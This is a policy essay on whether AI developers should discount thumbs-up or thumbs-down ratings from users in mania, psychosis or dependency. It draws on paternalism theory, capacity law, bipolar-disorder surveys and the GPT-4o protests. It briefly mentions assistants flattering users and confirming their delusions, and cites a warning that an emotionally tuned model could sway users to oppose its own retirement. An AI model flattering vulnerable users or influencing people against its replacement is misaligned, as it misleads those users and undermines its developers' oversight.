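
Suppose a manic user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that calls their plan to buy six restaurants brilliant. If the company treats that rating as evidence of how good the reply was, and the rating is unreliable, then discarding it doesn't deprive the user of anything they were owed.

A rating can also count as a vote on how a shared assistant should behave. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training on comparisons can work like a voting rule. Elections don't weight ballots by how well each voter reasons, so unreliability is a much weaker reason to drop a rating if it is a vote. User feedback is already a poor election, because most people never rate anything, a few rate constantly, and the company decides how much their approval counts against its other rewards. But unlike low turnout, which can affect any group, a filter removes people because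 of their apparent mental state, and these people have the most at stake in how the assistant handles a crisis.

The click may instead express a wish for more replies like this one. A company that trains one model for everybody can't grant individual wishes, so ignoring this one denies the user little. Ignoring it would deny them more if the company used ratings to adapt the assistant to each person. OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, so someone who wants a warmer assistant doesn't have to ask for one through ratings.

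| What the rating is | What the user loses if it is discounted | What would justify discounting it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Nothing, if the rating is unreliable | Measurements showing that such ratings mislead |
| A vote | A say in how a shared assistant behaves | A rule that the excluded users could themselves accept |
| A wish | Some chance of getting what they asked for | Serious harm from granting it |

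### Whether ignoring a rating interferes with anyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act, or failure to act, by three conditions:

- It interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person has not consented.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

Silent discounting clearly meets the condition about consent, which also covers people who neither agree nor refuse because they don't know what is happening.

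It is harder to show that discounting ratings interferes with users, because they can still submit ratings and their conversations stay the same. The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have interfered with the child's liberty. Users likewise have no obvious claim to have a company train on their ratings.

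That defense weakens if the company misleads people. The encyclopedia's clear cases of interference include lying and withholding information that someone has a right to. Suppose clicking the thumbs-up button brings up a message thanking the user for improving the assistant, and a dependent user spends an evening carefully rating forty replies because of it. If the company's filter discards every rating, the company has wasted the user's effort by deceiving them.

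Discounting ratings usually doesn't meet the condition about motive, because a company does it mainly to protect other users from the effects of misleading ratings. The rater may also benefit if they keep using the assistant, but that is not the only reason for the rule. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a wider definition that accepts indifference to a person's preferences in place of a lack of consent. That definition still requires limiting the person's liberty or interfering with their decisions for their own good, so it would not cover most discounting either.

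The objection is stronger when made on behalf of future users. The encyclopedia gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. It calls this "impure" paternalism because the law restricts more people than it protects. Discounting has a similar structure. The company sets aside one manic user's approval so that the assistant will be less likely to confirm the next manic user's delusions, even though the next user may want them confirmed. Anyone who thinks this is wrong is objecting to how the company wants its assistant to reply. They would have the same complaint if the company had used paid annotators instead of user ratings to get the same result.

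### Mistaken beliefs and unusual values

Even if discounting is paternalistic, it may be justified. The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge. According to the encyclopedia, a soft paternalist would stop the person only to find out whether they know about the damage, and let them cross if they do. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop them even if they know.

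Soft paternalism allows a company to hold a rating until the person has recovered and then ask whether they stand by it. Permanently excluding the rating is harder to defend on this view because the company never asks. A soft paternalist could accept it only if the company had no practical way to do so.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A weak paternalist would restrain someone who jumps from a window expecting to float down, but not someone who jumps because they think spontaneity is important. A strong paternalist might restrain both. This distinction makes discounting easier to justify in cases of delusion. A user who approves of a reply because it supports their false belief that their neighbors have planted microphones would presumably reject it if they knew the truth.

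Dependency is a harder case because some people who spend their evenings with a chatbot know exactly what it is and prefer it to the company available to them. If a developer discounts their ratings because it thinks they should want human friends, it is correcting their values. Discounting is easier to justify when the habit conflicts with the user's own goals, as when someone writes that they keep coming back although they know they shouldn't. A single dependency label would not distinguish between these two kinds of user.

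### Capacity to judge a reply

Doctors and courts face a similar problem when a patient refuses treatment. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise choice alone does not prove that they lack it. Capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

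The act does not govern thumbs-up buttons, but its approach fits them well. Someone who believes they carry a message from God may still be able to judge whether a recipe worked, or whether the assistant understood a question about rent, so each rating should be assessed by whether the person could judge that particular reply. A company that followed the act's approach would give every rating full weight unless it found a specific reason to lower it, such as a reply that confirms the belief the illness has distorted. This favors discounting particular ratings over excluding whole conversations.

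The act also requires proof that incapacity is more likely than not. In the earlier precision example, 23% of flags for severe vulnerability and 6% of flags for psychosis or mania were correct, so neither kind would meet that standard. With a second, independent check, the flags for severe vulnerability would meet it, but even a correct flag shows only that a person is in crisis, not that they have misjudged a reply.

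The comparison may set too high a standard. The presumption of capacity protects people from having others take over their medical care or money. Someone whose thumbs-up is discounted loses much less, and a company that keeps a misleading rating can harm people who never agreed to the risk. It would be reasonable to accept weaker evidence for discounting a rating than for compelling treatment.

Disability-rights advocates reject the legal test of mental capacity. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) explains that the UN committee that interprets the convention regards mental capacity as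 a flawed concept and has called for an end to both capacity assessment and involuntary treatment. The committee does support advance planning.

On the committee's view, a company should not give a person's word less weight because a test shows mental impairment. A rule that applies to everyone is easier to defend. If a company discounts every thumbs-up for a reply that endorses a dangerous falsehood, it doesn't need to decide who is ill. The rule will still affect people with delusions more often than others, but the company will discount their ratings because of what the assistant wrote, as it would anyone else's.

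### What people with bipolar disorder say about their own judgment in mania

The encyclopedia describes another justification for paternalism, based on what people would agree to if they were well informed. People who know they are prone to depression might agree in advance to brief interventions to prevent suicide. Psychiatry applies this idea in self-binding directives, in which a person who is well instructs clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future severe episode.

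Gergel and colleagues surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK in late 2017. They asked whether it is a good idea for a person to state that others should respect their advance care plan even if the person disagrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 120 (13%) were neutral, and 90 (10%) answered "probably no" or "definitely no".

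The researchers then analyzed the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words.

| Reason or concern | 463 who endorsed the idea | 37 who were ambivalent | 65 who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical problems with writing or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Most supporters cited distorted judgment, and they mentioned the danger of going untreated much less often. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". These responses are the best available evidence that many people would want others to set aside their approval of a grandiose reply. About 62% of the 565 respondents had been in a psychiatric hospital, and 34% had been detained there involuntarily. Detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36%) than among those who rejected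 the idea (25%), so opposition did not come mainly from people who had been detained.

One of the minority who rejected directives described mania as happy and productive, and said severe depression was far more destructive for them. Another wrote, "I'm still a human and have the right to make decisions". A company that applied one rule to everyone with signs of mania would treat these people in a way they have explicitly rejected.

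The 77% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and that includes carers. Those who explained their answers were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it did not mention compulsory treatment. People who distrust psychiatry may also be less likely to join a charity's mailing list or answer its surveys.

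Ratings also differ from treatment in ways that could change people's answers. People write self-binding directives to protect themselves and choose the terms, whereas a company chooses the terms of a discounting filter, which mainly protects other people. Someone who would let a trusted doctor overrule them might not trust a company's software to do the same. But discounting a rating has much lower stakes than taking someone to a hospital. The survey doesn't show which difference would matter more to people, and it didn't select anyone because of grief or dependency on a chatbot.

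Smaller studies have looked at directives more closely. Dutch law has recognized them since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in the Netherlands with personal or professional experience of them. In Germany, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, conducted 17 interviews with people with bipolar disorder, relatives and professionals, and held a focus group with five researchers. Both studies present directives as having risks as well as benefits, even though the person consents in advance, which users do not do when their ratings are silently discounted.

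### Disbelief and prejudice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credence than it deserves. Her best-known example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a truthful Black defendant. An honest mistake about someone's reliability does not count, because it does not come from prejudice.

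In *Epistemic Injustice in Psychiatry* (2017), Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue that people with mental disorders are even more exposed to epistemic injustice than people with physical illnesses. For example, when a patient reports that a drug makes them feel worse, staff may record the complaint as a symptom. Gergel and colleagues mention a Louisiana law that requires a clinician to certify people's capacity before they write an advance directive about mental health treatment, but not one about physical treatment. The requirement casts doubt on these people's judgment even when they are well. Gergel and colleagues found that respondents had insight into how illness affected them, and cite other studies in which people with bipolar disorder understood their condition well between episodes.

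Discounting could do similar harm to people with something true to report. Imagine a suicidal user who writes for an hour about a brother who died. Three times the assistant answers with the same paragraph and helpline number. The user gives the third reply a thumbs-down and closes the chat. A clinician reading the transcript might judge the reply safe, but the user knows that it was useless and ended the conversation. If the company excludes the rating because the user was suicidal, it discards a complaint that hardly anyone else could have made.

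Companies already have strong reasons to prefer cautious, standard replies in a crisis, including the fear of lawsuits. Complaints from people who receive these replies counteract that preference. If a filter removes the complaints, the assistant may become steadily more scripted with the people it was supposed to help, while the company's safety scores improve. No published study appears to have measured how people in crisis rate scripted replies, so nobody knows how often this happens.

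### Whether the discount follows reliability

A defender of discounting can answer that the filter weighs ratings by their reliability, not by who gave them. The same user's rating of a spreadsheet formula still counts, even if the user has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. If ratings given during mania do mislead training, giving them less weight reflects their reliability and is not a testimonial injustice.

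This answer is good in principle, but a company would have to show that it describes its own filter. It would first need to measure whether flagged ratings are misleading, which no published study has done. Until someone does, a company that discounts these ratings is assuming that people in crisis give misleading feedback. That is plausible for a manic user who approves of a delusion, but much less so for a grieving user who objects to a scripted reply.

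The company would also have to treat equally unreliable ratings alike. Cheng and colleagues found that people in general prefer flattering replies. If the company counts their approval of flattery in full but discounts a manic user's, it applies a double standard, because it disbelieves one group for a common weakness. It could justify the difference by showing that the manic user's ratings are worse or that the errors they cause are more dangerous.

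A detector might also flag users for mentioning a diagnosis rather than for their current state. A company could check this by taking conversations about ordinary subjects and adding a sentence such as "I have bipolar disorder" to half of them, changing nothing else. If the detector flags that half more often, it is responding to the diagnosis.

Detector errors make discounting harder to defend. The detector discussed earlier flags about 13,000 of a million rated conversations for severe vulnerability, and about 10,000 of those flags are mistaken. If about 20% of these ratings are thumbs-down, as in the Claude data overall, excluding the flagged ratings deletes about 2,600 complaints, about 2,000 of them from people who were not severely vulnerable. Random mistakes would be mainly a data problem, but if the mistakes fall mostly on bereaved people, devout people or teenagers, members of those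 groups are believed less because of who they are, even if nobody at the company is prejudiced.

### Protests over GPT-4o and rerouted conversations

No company has disclosed that it discounts these ratings, so no users have publicly protested the practice. But users have protested other measures that OpenAI took partly to protect people in distress, and their complaints suggest how they would react to discounting.

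In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the older model for paying users within days after an outcry under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during nine days of that protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it in practical ways, often for work. One poster compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

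Of the 192 posts about practical reliance, 93 also expressed attachment. A company that filtered out every post expressing attachment, on the grounds that the attachment was unhealthy, would have lost almost half of the practical complaints, including any from people who had correctly noticed that the new model did their work less well.

Lai also found that posts mentioning the loss of a choice of model were more likely to include language about rights, consent and fair treatment (28%, against 15% of other posts). Among the 31 posts with strongly coercive wording, such as "forced", the figure was 52%. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice did not contain significantly more grief or language about friendship. These are correlations in a small group of people who chose to post, but they suggest that users object to how a company makes a decision as well as to the result.

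On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, and it began doing so later that month. In a late September statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Many users had not expected the switching. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and argued that adults deserve to choose a model that fits their tolerance for risk.

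Rerouting, like discounting, uses software to check conversations for signs of distress. It is more intrusive because it changes the reply the person receives. Users can also notice rerouting and complain about it, but nothing on the screen shows them that a rating was discounted.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Entrepreneur reported that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save the model and that several wrongful death lawsuits mention it. The campaign was still going in October, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 quoted a supporter who said the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

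*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the movement, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these posts, 27,560 contained one or more specific claims or demands.

| Claim or demand | Share of posts that made any |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| OpenAI should restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
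| OpenAI should stop or reverse rerouting and similar interventions | 21% |
| Users should control which model they use | 20% |
| Others should stop portraying these users as addicted, delusional or fake | 13% |

Posts against rerouting and similar interventions cited quality more often than rights. About 39% argued that the alternatives were inadequate, and 30% cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, while 15% appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. Many of these people were offering evidence about the product, as users also do when they give a thumbs-down. The 13% of posts that objected to users being portrayed as delusional came close to Fricker's argument.

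A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its coding of reasons but not its coding of claims. Accounts posted about ten times each on average, so a core of committed users may have written much of the material. Wu did not try to infer anyone's mental state, and the data don't show how many posters were in crisis.

The protests also show how discounting feedback can become immune to criticism. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. The warning may well be right, but if a company attributes every complaint from an attached user to the attachment, no such user can ever give it a reason to change course. The paper takes the better approach of testing what users say. They had called GPT-4o's successors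 "cold" and "robotic", so it compared the models and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Users can still be right that a new model helps them less, even if they are wrong about why.

OpenAI says feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so these users influenced later models through public pressure as well as any ratings they gave. People who are acutely suicidal or psychotic are much less likely to organize a petition, and for some of them a rating may be the only way they complain.

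### Keeping the complaints

The simplest way to preserve these users' say is to exclude their thumbs-up ratings and keep their thumbs-down ratings. This would keep the complaint about the repeated helpline number and the low ratings from people who regret following the assistant's advice, but it would also keep low ratings from deluded users who received a careful correction. As the worked example of weighting showed, dropping only the approvals can also teach the reward model that users in crisis dislike a kind of reply that most of them liked.

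A company can avoid this by treating the complaints as reports instead of training data. Staff would read a sample, look for replies that several people rejected, and rewrite the guidance for such cases. The complaints would then influence the assistant through their content, without anyone having to assign them a numerical weight.

That works only if the complaint has some content. *Unheard and Misunderstood* (Mockaitytė, 2025), an undergraduate thesis on adults with ADHD, points out that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a long reply can't show which parts were accurate. The thesis draws on another of Fricker's ideas, hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make an experience understood because society lacks the concepts for it. It reviews published training methods and does not measure effects on users, but its suggestion to accept free-text feedback is sensible here. A developer can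 learn far more from "You already gave me that number" than from a thumbs-down. The company should ask the user's permission before a person reads the surrounding conversation.

### Asking again after the crisis

Asking users to rate a reply again after they recover lets them correct their own ratings, which no expert can do for them. It also suits both sides of the bipolar survey, because people who think mania distorted their judgment can withdraw a thumbs-up, and people who stand by their rating can confirm it.

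The later rating may be no more accurate than the first. A person who bought the six restaurants and lost their savings may condemn every reply from that week, including one that sensibly urged them to sleep. The company also needs a rule for people who don't answer. If it drops their ratings, it will probably still exclude most of the flagged group.

The request could upset users, because it shows that the company noticed something. The company could avoid this by sending the same request to a random sample of all users, so that nobody who received one could infer that software had marked them as manic. The company would also learn from the other users' replies how often healthy people change their minds, which it needs to know before it can call anyone's ratings unreliable.

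### Consent in advance

A company could also borrow from self-binding directives by adding a setting that lets users choose, while they are well, to have it ignore any thumbs-up they give while they appear manic. They could describe their own warning signs, such as messages at four in the morning or sudden talk of investments, which would help the company detect mania. This remedy addresses the paternalism objection most directly, because the user has chosen the rule.

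The setting can't bind people as firmly as a psychiatric directive does. Privacy law in the EU and Washington State lets people withdraw consent, so a user could switch it off during a manic episode. That is probably acceptable for something as minor as a rating. The company could ask users to renew their choice each year to keep it from becoming outdated, a common worry among the survey's respondents.

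Few people would be likely to find a setting that let them consent in advance to having these ratings discounted, and those who did would tend to know their illness well. Someone in a first manic episode, or someone who doesn't recognize that they have become dependent, would not have signed up. Advance consent can protect the autonomy of people who already manage an illness, but it can't clean the reward data on its own.

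### Telling users

Discounting ratings openly takes little effort and avoids deceiving users. A company could state next to the rating buttons that it doesn't train on every rating and may leave out those from conversations that appear to involve a crisis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly proposes that officials who steer people's choices should not hide what they are doing from the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that openness need not make such measures less effective. In a study of end-of-life care, a default option worked just as well when people knew why it was there.

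A company that discounts these ratings has to explain this where people give the rating, not just in a blog post. Users called OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations to another model secret, even though the company had announced it weeks earlier.

Telling individuals that the company discounted their rating is riskier. The message would amount to an unrequested diagnosis, and the detector is often wrong. A person who believes that somebody is monitoring them could take the message as proof. A possible compromise is to tell only users who ask, as OpenAI does about which model is active when it reroutes conversations. But the company would then have to store the flag, which would undo the privacy benefit of deleting it. A general notice, with a setting to opt out of the scan, avoids the problem.

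### Panels of people with lived experience

Tahseen argues that any plan to involve clinicians in judging training data needs safeguards, and lists representation of people with lived experience, transparent criteria and external audits. A panel of people who have been through mania, psychosis or dependency could help write the discounting rule. They might decide, for example, never to count approval of a confirmed delusion but always to count complaints about coldness. This comes closest to giving the affected group back the influence that discounting takes away.

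The panel would have to be large enough to include people who disagree. About 10% of the respondents with bipolar disorder rejected self-binding directives. If a company drew ten of these respondents at random, it would have a 36% chance of getting nobody who had rejected them. With twenty, the chance would still be 13%. The company should therefore deliberately recruit some members who disagree with discounting.

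Even a well-chosen panel consists of people who are well enough to attend meetings. They can explain what helped them in the past, but the assistant and the ways people use it will have changed since. They may also judge their former selves harshly. Some supporters of self-binding described their thinking during illness in terms that Gergel and colleagues call stigmatizing. To learn how the current assistant treats people in crisis, the panel would need to read some of the complaints those people submit.
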